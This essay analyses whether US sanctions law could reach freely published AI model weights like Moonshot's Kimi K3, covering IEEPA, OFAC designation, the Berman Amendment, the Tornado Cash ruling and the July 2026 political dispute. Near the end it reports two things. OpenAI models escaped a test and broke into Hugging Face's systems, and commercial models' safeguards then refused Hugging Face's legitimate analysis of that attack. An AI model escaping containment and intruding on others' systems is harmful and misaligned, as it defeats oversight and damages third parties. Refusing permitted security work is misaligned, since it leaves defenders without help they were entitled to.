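# Whether economic sanctions law can reach freely published AI model weights

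## Open weights, how US sanctions work, and the threat of July 2026

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained model as files that anyone can download, instead of only selling access to it over the internet. Economic sanctions are government orders that freeze the property of named foreigners and forbid the government's own people to do business with them. In July 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese developers of open-weight models. The Treasury has sanctioned many foreign companies and could, in principle, sanction these. It is much less clear what a sanction would do to files that a company has already given away. Americans hold copies of them, some American firms host them, and others have built products on them.

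The question is mainly one of US law, because the United States would impose the sanctions and many of the people who hold the files are American. China could also restrict the same models. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from its top AI laboratories. Such limits might stop the next release, but they would not determine what an American host may do with a file already on its servers.

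### What a weight file is and how it spreads

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its code specifies which multiplications and additions happen in what order, and its weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the function predicts text well. The developer then saves them to disk as an ordinary but very large data file. Nobody can read the file as prose, and it does nothing until someone loads it, together with the code, onto suitable hardware. The user then has a working model and needs nothing more from the developer.

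A developer who keeps the weights private can instead sell AI as a service, answering customers' requests through an API, a connection over which one program queries another. Developers can cut off an API customer at any time, but they cannot take back copies of weights they have published.

The release behind the events of July 2026 was Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system, according to the Reuters report *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026). The weights were not public for the first eleven days. Customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service, but outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world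 with frontier-level results* (2026) noted. Moonshot AI's release page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), carried a countdown and the promise "Open weights, released right here on this page". The page is hosted by Hugging Face, an American company whose site is the main public library of AI models.

The files appeared there on 27 July. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that they came to 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte for each of the 2.8 trillion numbers. That is too much for a laptop, but a company with a rack of servers can handle it. Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards users' requests to firms that run models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, 3 dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of input and 15 dollars per million of output.

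Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also upload them again under another name, creating a mirror identical to the original. Users can also modify the weights. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new data, so that it gets better at a task such as medical coding. Quantisation means rounding the weights to fewer digits, so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Either process produces a derivative, a new file computed from the old one, which its maker can publish in turn. After a few rounds, a file may be circulating that no one at Moonshot has ever seen, though most of what it can do came from Moonshot's training run.

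American companies were using earlier Kimi models in several of these ways before K3 existed. According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for "lower-level work". The AI company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Inkling has the weakest link to Moonshot, because on that account it learned from text that Kimi generated and need not contain any of Kimi's weights. An official who wanted to restrict "Kimi" would have to decide which of these uses to cover.

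Model weights that are free to download can still come with licence terms. In July 2025 Moonshot released an earlier model, K2, under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people do almost anything with software, but added a condition that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2". Under the stricter K3 licence, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. A hobbyist or small firm can therefore download the weights and never deal with Moonshot, while a large cloud host must sign a contract with it, which puts them in very different positions for sanctions purposes.

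### How a sanction works

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), whose central section is *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code. To use it, the President first declares a national emergency. He must report to Congress why the circumstances amount to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He must also consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report again every six months. These emergencies can last for years. President George W. Bush declared one over Zimbabwe in March 2003, and he and his successors renewed it every year up to 2022.

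The President then issues an executive order that describes the conduct that exposes a person to sanctions and delegates the daily work to the Treasury Secretary. If an existing emergency and order cover the conduct, the Treasury doesn't need new ones. Congress sometimes writes the criteria itself. For example, a provision on espionage in cyberspace, published on govinfo, allows the President to use IEEPA to "block and prohibit all transactions in all property and interests in property" of the people it describes.

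The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then designates a person or company by adding them to its public list of Specially Designated Nationals. OFAC does this administratively, without a prior trial, though the listed party can petition for removal or sue. Companies at least half owned by listed persons face the same restrictions, even if the companies are not named.

Designation immediately blocks any property of the listed person that is in the United States or held by a US person. The foreign owner keeps title, but nobody may move, sell or use the property without permission. The US chapter of Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, defines a US person in the usual way, as a citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the country. Holders of blocked property must report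 it to OFAC within ten business days and again every year. Foreigners can also be liable for "causing" a US person to commit a violation, and dealings in US dollars or US-origin technology can bring them within OFAC's reach. A host in Singapore that bills in dollars would have to consider this too.

The power to block comes from one long clause, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1)(B). Its verbs are very broad. The President may "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" any "acquisition", "holding", "use", "transfer" or "importation" of, or any "dealing in", the thing concerned. But that thing must be "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". If a public weight file is not property, or if Moonshot keeps no interest in the copy on an American's disk, the clause does not cover that copy, even though the model was made in China.

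Congress has also made an exception, the Berman Amendment, under which the President may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994, inserting the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and adding compact disks and CD-ROMs to the examples.

Blocking orders usually prohibit services too. US persons may not provide services to a blocked person or receive services from one, whether or not money changes hands. Even a lawyer who wants to represent a listed client needs a licence from OFAC. A general licence is a published permission that covers everyone who meets its terms. OFAC often issues one to give businesses some weeks to wind down contracts with a newly listed company. A specific licence permits one applicant to carry out one described transaction.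 The Treasury could therefore designate a developer and, on the same day, issue a licence letting Americans go on using models already published.

The statute sets a maximum civil penalty for a violation of 250,000 dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the Treasury raises the fixed sum each year for inflation. Because a free download has a transaction value of zero, the fixed sum would be the maximum for most users of open weights. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on someone who had no reason to know of the violation, though it considers awareness, harm and the quality of the offender's compliance programme. Criminal punishment requires wilfulness and can reach 20 years in prison and a fine of a million dollars. In April 2024 Congress extended the government's time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten.

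Enforcement has been lighter than those maximums suggest, and uneven. Chambers counts 47 OFAC enforcement actions since June 2023, worth over 2.1 billion dollars, and nearly half of that sum came from one settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Adani Enterprises case is more instructive for companies far down a supply chain. Adani agreed in May 2026 to pay 275 million dollars. It had bought liquefied petroleum gas from a trader in Dubai, and OFAC determined that it had ignored signs that the gas was really Iranian, so buying through a middleman did not protect it. It is unclear how far this applies to a company that downloads Kimi from a mirror, since Adani paid for a cargo from an embargoed country and the user of a mirror may pay nobody.

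If OFAC designated Moonshot, American banks would clearly have to freeze any accounts it held with them, and American customers would have to stop paying for its API. A large American host could not sign the agreement that the K3 licence requires, and Hugging Face would have to consider whether running Moonshot's page was a service to a blocked person. It is less clear how sanctions would affect copies of the weights that others already hold. A university with K3 on its own machines has paid Moonshot nothing, owes it nothing and may never have contacted it. Whether the university would be holding blocked property depends on what "property" and "any interest" mean, and on whether the Berman Amendment covers model weights.

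### The threat of July 2026

The administration had been complaining for months about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to give a smaller or cheaper model the abilities of a larger one. In April 2026 the State Department ordered a diplomatic push to publicise what it called widespread theft of this kind by Chinese companies, including Moonshot, according to a cable that Reuters saw. In June, however, the administration held off on adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the listing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

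Moonshot then released K3, which it said performed close to Fable, the leading model of the American company Anthropic. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, likened investors' reaction to the one an earlier Chinese release had caused.

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the administration was "showing signs" of moving toward a ban on advanced Chinese models. Its sources described several earlier attempts, mostly from 2025. Commerce had considered Entity List entries for a number of Chinese laboratories and had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at their open models. Security agencies had considered a public warning. The White House had considered an executive order under which US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability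 for a breach. The sources said that officials worried about stifling innovation had blocked all of these, but some of those officials had since left. One source doubted that a formal ban would come and expected procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure to have the same effect more slowly. None of the measures in the report was an OFAC sanction. The report deserves some caution because its sources were anonymous and officials distanced themselves from it within a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

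Bessent brought up sanctions the next day, 21 July, on Fox Business. He said the administration supported open-source models but not theft of intellectual property. The government-technology outlet MeriTalk quoted him as saying that if overseas models were "stealing from our great companies, we have the ability to sanction them". Officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, he said, presumably meaning traces of the American models' output. The Treasury would look into it "in the coming days or weeks". "You can't use counterfeit goods," he said of the models' users, and he raised the possibility of making companies tell their customers when they deploy a Chinese model.

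OFAC's sanctions list names people and companies, along with some of their identifiable property, such as ships. It covers a model only as the property of someone listed, although Bessent's threat, taken literally, was to sanction models themselves.

He was more specific in a post on X on 22 July, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP". His targets were now "PRC firms" that carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation amounting to theft, and he said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for them. He did not mention files, copies or American hosts. The Japanese technology site PC Watch reproduced the post, and Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) gives its date.

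On the same day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused a company by name. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote. According to PC Watch, he added that Moonshot had built a platform for large-scale distillation that switched between methods to escape detection. He also alleged that it had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. He said legitimate distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, has an important place in open research, but he objected to distilling covertly and at scale to take proprietary technology. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, as Chow (2026) observed in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and AI researchers disagreed over whether the release dates made this possible.

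Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied distillation in an interview with Chinese state media on Monday 20 July, Egypt Independent reported. Kratsios posted his own version of the charge two days later, and Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, responded. Xia wrote sarcastically that, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, surely a Guinness record. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn carried the response in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

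Xia's point is a fair objection to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's outputs late in development to refine an existing model. The starting date, on which the denial partly rests, is also doubtful. Acharya and Chiacu write that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, which implies that some people had access to it before 1 July. None of this shows that Moonshot used Fable's outputs, and no evidence for the accusation has been published.

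All these threats came before Moonshot released the weights. On 22 July it still held the K3 files, and if it had been designated that week, Hugging Face would have faced a simple choice of whether to let a blocked company publish on its site. Moonshot released the files on schedule five days later, and after that any designation would have had to account for copies.

No designation of Moonshot or any other developer of a leading open model had come to light by early December 2026. OFAC did block a group of Chinese entities on 19 October under a 2022 statute on trade-secret theft. The group included several Beijing venture-capital partnerships, which are listed in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

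## Three answers and who gives them

The question about the university's copy of K3 has three possible answers. Sanctions might reach the weight files, wherever they are. They might reach dealings with the developer but not the published files. Or they might reach neither the files nor most of what people do with them. Hardly anyone who argued about Chinese models in the summer of 2026 gave one of these answers in full. Most argued over whether the government should restrict the models and said little about whether it legally could. The legal arguments below therefore come partly from what officials, lawyers and companies said and partly from the statute.

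### The case that sanctions can reach the weights

This case starts from the breadth of IEEPA's blocking clause, which lets the President forbid "holding" and "use." An American who runs K3 on a server does both. Congress would have had little reason to include those words if it had only wanted to stop money flowing abroad.

Moonshot also seems to have kept an interest in the model. A licence is an owner's permission, and Moonshot could hardly demand a separate agreement from large hosts if it had given up every right. On this view, a free download is like a truck lent without charge. If the government sanctions the truck's owner, the borrower has to stop driving it because it still belongs to the owner.

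Someone making this case would also deny that weights are information or speech. People load Moonshot's 2.8 trillion numbers onto hardware to get work done, as they would install an engine, not to learn what Moonshot thinks. Writing on export rules gives this description some support. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, examined whether the department had the power to do this. A footnote describes weights, combined with a model's architecture, as "the entire, functioning model" and concludes that access to them is probably a release of technology. But the export rules treat some "information necessary" to develop controlled items as technology, so calling weights technology does little to show that they are not information.

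The remaining argument is about security, since a hidden backdoor does as much damage in a free model as in a paid one. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas warned of such backdoors in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July, adding that audits give only limited assurance. Cotton (2026) said China had an "aggressive AI diffusion strategy" and cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. He was especially worried that defence contractors write military software with tools from Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. If a rival state gains influence by releasing models for free, an exemption for free files would protect the practice that worries him.

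Cotton asked for strict export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open models. His letter supports the security premise, but in it he neither asked for sanctions nor took a position on IEEPA.

No Treasury official is known to have argued, either, that Americans' copies of public weights are property the Treasury can block. That claim is an interpretation of the sanctions statute. Bessent's remark that "you can't use counterfeit goods" was about users, but he did not explain how sanctions law would apply to them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists measures that officials floated, including an emergency declaration under IEEPA to restrict "commercial transactions involving Chinese AI models". That would target the models as well as the firms, though a free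 download may not be a commercial transaction.

One objection is that a designation would immediately turn a very large number of ordinary files into contraband. Defenders could answer that OFAC could issue a general licence for universities and hobbyists and keep the prohibition for commercial hosts. But people would then need the government's permission to keep a file that anyone abroad could still download.

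### The case that sanctions can reach only dealings with the developer

Sanctions are meant to isolate a person or company. Designating Moonshot would end its technical support to Americans, their joint work with its researchers, and their payments to it. The Treasury could enforce all of this without restricting downloaded copies of the model. Moonshot might gain some prestige from the copies that Americans run on their own machines, but a ban on running them would mostly burden the users.

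With this approach, the Treasury would also avoid the hardest legal disputes, because it would not have to show that a public file is property or that it falls outside the exemption for information. OFAC also has experience cutting off services. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

The administration's own statements, including Bessent's post about "PRC firms", mostly fit this answer. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted them as a possible basis for action against Chinese companies "without broadly restricting the open-weight models" that American businesses rely on. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating how far to intervene. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for makers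 of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers, all of which would have restricted dealings with the developers. They backed off, at least for a time, after an outcry from Silicon Valley.

The White House went a little further in a framework for testing powerful models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. This is weak evidence about sanctions, because the framework concerns cooperation before release, and the argument over access to Chinese models was continuing separately.

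Some commentators want the government to draw the line in the same place. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States should be prepared to sanction Chinese laboratories for "industrial-scale fraud", but not for distillation as such. It says Washington already has the legal tools to do this. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm with AI investments, writes for the Atlantic Council that regulators and prosecutors should "focus on conduct, not code". He wants them to enforce the rules against credential fraud, prosecute trade-secret theft where the law applies, and restrict prohibited entities' access to advanced chips. The government could refuse to buy Chinese models without stopping private companies from running public weights.

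These are recommendations about where to aim sanctions. Neither author argues that IEEPA obliges the Treasury to leave published copies alone, so that half of the answer is also a construction. It also has a practical difficulty, because the largest hosts need a contract with Moonshot and so cannot offer the weights without dealing with the developer. A designation aimed only at such dealings could push K3 off some big American platforms while a small company went on running the same weights.

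### The case that sanctions can reach neither the file nor most use of it

An owner can normally keep other people away from what he owns, but Moonshot can no longer do that with K3. Microsoft and other technology companies concede this risk of open weights in their open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026): "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." Anthropic makes the same observation in arguing for safety tests. Someone who holds that sanctions cannot reach the file would argue that if nobody can withdraw it, nobody owns it in the sense that IEEPA requires. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly about unchangeable cryptocurrency programs in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), though Moonshot's licence makes the comparison inexact.

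The next argument is that Congress removed the President's power to restrict information when it passed the Berman Amendment. One purpose was to keep embargoes from restricting information that the First Amendment protects, according to a briefing by the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2021). If the amendment's exemption covers weights, its bar on indirect regulation would also stop the Treasury from forbidding the hosting people need to get the file, even if the file itself were left unrestricted. This protection is much stronger than that of the developer-only answer, which would let officials block many of the services around the file.

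Publication may also be speech. The blog polispandit (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the encryption software that the government tried to control in the 1990s, until a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech. It calls that episode the closest precedent for controlling published weights. The comparison is suggestive, but programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, and developers don't produce weights for that purpose.

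Most use of the file would then be lawful too, though the Treasury could still stop payments to Moonshot and the use of its paid service.

The Harvard Law Review essay is the closest to a lawyer's statement of this position, but it addresses a different problem. It considers whether Treasury could have used IEEPA to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's models, and calls that basis "even shakier" than the export rules for three reasons. The Berman Amendment limits IEEPA, an existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports, not exports, and OFAC has no direct equivalent of the private letter by which Commerce imposed its restriction. Only the Berman point clearly applies to Kimi. American downloads of Chinese weights are imports, so the objection to the emergency order does not apply, and OFAC would not need a private letter if it could publicly designate Moonshot.

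A company called Legion Legaltech has raised the information argument for an AI model in court. It sued over the Commerce order on 23 June, and the essay cites its complaint for the argument that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. However, Fable's weights are private, and nobody has sanctioned Anthropic. The full argument, for public weights from a sanctioned foreign developer, is still theoretical.

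### Those who call a ban unwise

The companies that protested in July did not claim that the government lacked the power to act. The first of their two letters came from the Little Tech Association, a new group of start-ups, on 22 July. It was signed by 179 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Schnapper-Casteras, the letter warned that cutting off foreign models would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". It cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models to power their products. Those founders are not representative of American business, but a ban would affect them early.

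The signatories asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They accepted targeted safeguards. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that the association's director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". It also quotes a White House official who dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation".

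The letter of 24 July, which Microsoft published, is a separate document, although the Just Security article treats the two as one. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, had signed it by 3 August. It defends open weights in general and never mentions China. On distillation, it accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and calls for targeted legal remedies. A signatory could, without contradicting the letter, support sanctions on a developer that had committed fraud.

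OpenAI signed too, even though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position on 27 July, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

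Amodei wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought that banning American businesses from using them would not address the dangers he fears. His main fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so the ban would not prevent this. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will use open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but a ban on business use would probably not affect them. He would instead keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

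The statement does not discuss what the law allows or specify which "policy interventions" should deter distillation. The Just Security article expresses a suspicion that Anthropic's approach would let officials ban Chinese models on unproven allegations. Amodei did not propose that, but sanctions on the developers would be consistent with what he wrote.

Just Security proposes testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, whatever country they come from. Models that passed could enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw them later if new tests found a flaw. According to the article, China already screens models before release, though to control their content. The proposal assumes that some law can keep published weights off the market, and the article does not explain how regulators would withdraw a file that thousands of people had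 already downloaded.

The article's one legal objection is that using national-security powers to protect a company's intellectual property is "a clear abuse." It recommends that the company go instead to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can exclude infringing imports. Because the objection is to a sanction's purpose, it would not apply if the government sanctioned the weights for a real security reason.

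Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, argues that security also gives Americans a reason to keep these models. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren concludes that an outright ban makes no sense. Cotton's worry about backdoors remains, but a ban would also harm security.

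### Where the answers part

The Treasury could block a downloaded copy of K3 only if Moonshot still had an interest in the copy, the copy fell outside the Berman Amendment's exemption for information, and the First Amendment permitted the prohibition. The block would fail if any one of these conditions were not met, so the claim that sanctions reach the file is the hardest of the three answers to establish.

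Even if sanctions law cannot reach the file itself, it may apply to what hosts and users do with it. When Hugging Face stores Moonshot's page, a cloud company rents out K3 or an engineer publishes an improved version, each may be providing Moonshot with a service or acting only on their own behalf. If most of these acts count as services to Moonshot, a designation could remove K3 from the main American platforms without blocking any copies. If only payments and contracts count, most people who already use the weights could keep using them.

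## Is a published weight file property in which a foreign person has an interest?

The closest precedent for open weights is a cryptocurrency case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that OFAC could not block a set of published programs that nobody could control, because they were not "property". An American running K3 would rely heavily on this ruling. But because a weight file is stored on somebody's disk and usually comes with a licence, much of the dispute would instead be about whether Moonshot has an "interest" in the file, a word the Fifth Circuit did not interpret.

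### Tornado Cash and the code nobody could change

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that make cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Cryptocurrencies such as Ether record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns who owns an address can read that person's payment history. Tornado Cash hides the connection between addresses by pooling deposits. A user sends 100 Ether to a pool, receives a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 Ether to a different address. If many people use the pool at the same time, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. One of the plaintiffs had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. The Lazarus Group, a group of North Korean hackers, used it to launder stolen money.

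The Tornado Cash pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone sends them a request. Whoever manages a mutable smart contract can change or disconnect it, but nobody can alter or remove an immutable one, including the people who wrote it. The pools were mutable when the developers uploaded them in 2019. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" that permanently ended the developers' control over at least twenty contracts, including the pools.

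OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 and replaced the entry with a revised one that November. It treated Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, its other developers, and the holders of voting tokens called TORN, and it treated the smart contracts as that organisation's property. Americans could still copy the source code but could no longer put money through the pools, and six users sued.

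### Why the code was not property

IEEPA does not define "property", so the Fifth Circuit consulted dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the Act, and Supreme Court decisions on ownership. It concluded that property is something a person can own. Ownership requires some control, though not complete control, and the court called the right to exclude others one of the most essential parts of ownership. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools. The developers could not have kept the North Korean hackers out, and the hackers could still withdraw their money after OFAC imposed the sanctions.

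The Treasury fell back on OFAC's own definition of property, a long list that includes money, ships, royalties, "patents, trademarks or copyrights" and, towards the end, "services of any nature whatsoever" and "contracts of any nature whatsoever". The court answered that everything on the list is something people can own, so the general words at the end could not cover things that nobody can own.

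The appeals court also held that the pools were neither contracts nor services. A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who sends Ether to an immutable pool has no counterparty. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers a snack to anyone who puts in a coin. The appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner, who can restock it, unplug it or take it away. A service, in the sense the Treasury relied on, involves human effort. The pools involved none, and the court considered them tools that people use to perform a service.

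The case came at a bad time for the Treasury. For forty years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024, five months before the Fifth Circuit ruled, the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The trial judge, ruling in 2023, had given OFAC even more deference than *Chevron* required, asking only whether its position was "plainly inconsistent" with its own regulation.

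*Loper Bright* may matter less for IEEPA than for most statutes, however. IEEPA expressly authorises the President to issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and *Loper Bright* allows agencies some discretion where Congress has delegated the power to define a term. The Fifth Circuit did not decide how much weight this gives OFAC's list, because it found that the pools fell outside the list. Another court could give the list more weight. OFAC has not changed the list's wording since losing. The version in *31 CFR 528.314* (2025), which OFAC issued for a new sanctions programme in July 2025, still includes copyrights and contracts of any nature.

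### The contrary rulings and how the litigation ended

The Fifth Circuit reversed *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), a decision of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas. Judge Robert Pitman had found that Tornado Cash's founders, developers and token holders formed an association, which OFAC could designate. He held that by advertising the pools and publishing the code for people to use, Tornado Cash had made a standing offer to provide a service. He considered that offer a kind of contract, which OFAC lists as a form of property.

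He also found that Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools because it earned fees from them. About 84% of transactions went through "relayers", middlemen who pay the network's charges so that the withdrawing address needs no traceable money, and part of what they earned went to token holders. The Fifth Circuit read the record differently, concluding that the fees came from a separate, mutable contract and that the government had not shown that Tornado Cash itself, or any foreign token holder, received them.

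In October 2023, a second district judge, in Florida, sided with the Treasury in a case brought by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy advocacy group. According to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*, the judge, like the first, found that an association existed and that its smart contracts were blocked property.

The US Department of the Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to review its defeat. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court. The law firm Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) noted that the Treasury's public explanation cited "novel legal and policy issues" and presented the removal as discretionary. The Treasury thus gave up the sanctions without accepting the court's interpretation of the Act.

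Pitman did not think the removal settled the matter, because officials had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone and might reimpose the designation (Bitcoinist, *Crypto Privacy Victory*). On 28 April he declared the designation unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025). The Florida case ended that July, when the appeals court set aside the ruling in the Treasury's favour and ordered the judge to dismiss the suit. Coin Center's director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, said the government had not wanted to defend its "dangerously overbroad interpretation of sanctions laws" (Cointelegraph, *Court ends Coin Center-US Treasury Appeal Over Tornado Cash*, 2025).

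The Fifth Circuit's opinion is the only appellate ruling on whether OFAC can block published code as property. It binds federal judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it, and OFAC could still designate Moonshot on the theory that the Fifth Circuit rejected.

### How well the comparison fits model weights

Moonshot can't recall K3, just as the Tornado Cash developers can't recall the pools, and it can't stop a North Korean hacker from running a copy. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a weight file would also be a tool rather than a service, because it does nothing until somebody loads it, and someone who runs it for customers provides the service.

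The court's treatment of mutable contracts limits the comparison. It accepted that people can own some smart contracts, in the sense that developers who keep control can disconnect them. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency finance, reports that the Treasury later argued the court had reached no firm conclusion on whether Tornado Cash's own mutable contracts were property. *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP, predicts that the ruling will have a limited reach, because contracts may well be property where an organisation still controls its network or can shut some people out. Moonshot clearly controls its paid API. It can also replace or remove the files on its Hugging Face page, as can Hugging Face, but it has no control over a mirror that someone else uploaded.

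A downloaded copy of K3 also differs from a Tornado Cash pool because a university can keep everyone else away from its copy, while no one can keep other people out of a pool. The university can also delete its copy. The file therefore seems to pass the Fifth Circuit's test for property, with the university as the obvious owner. If so, the government would not need to argue that weights in general are property, but it would have to show that Moonshot still has an interest in a file that belongs to someone else.

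The university could reply that the owner of a disk does not own the information on it, and that OFAC wants to restrict the model, which exists in thousands of places at once. This argument is closer to the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about the pools. But IEEPA covers "holding" and "use" of property, and an American holds a particular copy. The court's practical worry that sanctions could not switch off the pools also has less force here, because an American cloud company ordered to stop running K3 could do so within the hour, leaving only the copies abroad running.

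The remaining difference is that Moonshot claims legal rights in K3. Legal rights can let an owner exclude people even without physical control. A songwriter cannot remove a recording from the world's hard drives, but can still sue a company that uses it in an advertisement. In *Van Loon*, the Treasury compared the pools to patents and copyrights. The Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because people can own those rights and nobody could own the pools. The court added that the government could not rely on this justification because OFAC had not given it in the memorandum explaining its designation. If OFAC designated Moonshot, it could include the copyright argument in its memorandum.

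### Whether anyone holds copyright in weights

The argument would work only if the weights were protected by copyright. US law protects "original works of authorship", and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about phone listings, that a work needs at least a little creativity and that labour and expense are not enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the author must also be human.

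Weights fit these rules badly. Engineers choose the training data, the architecture and the settings, but an optimisation procedure calculates K3's 2.8 trillion weights. In the law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that weights are largely not copyrightable, which makes it unclear whether a developer has anything to license.

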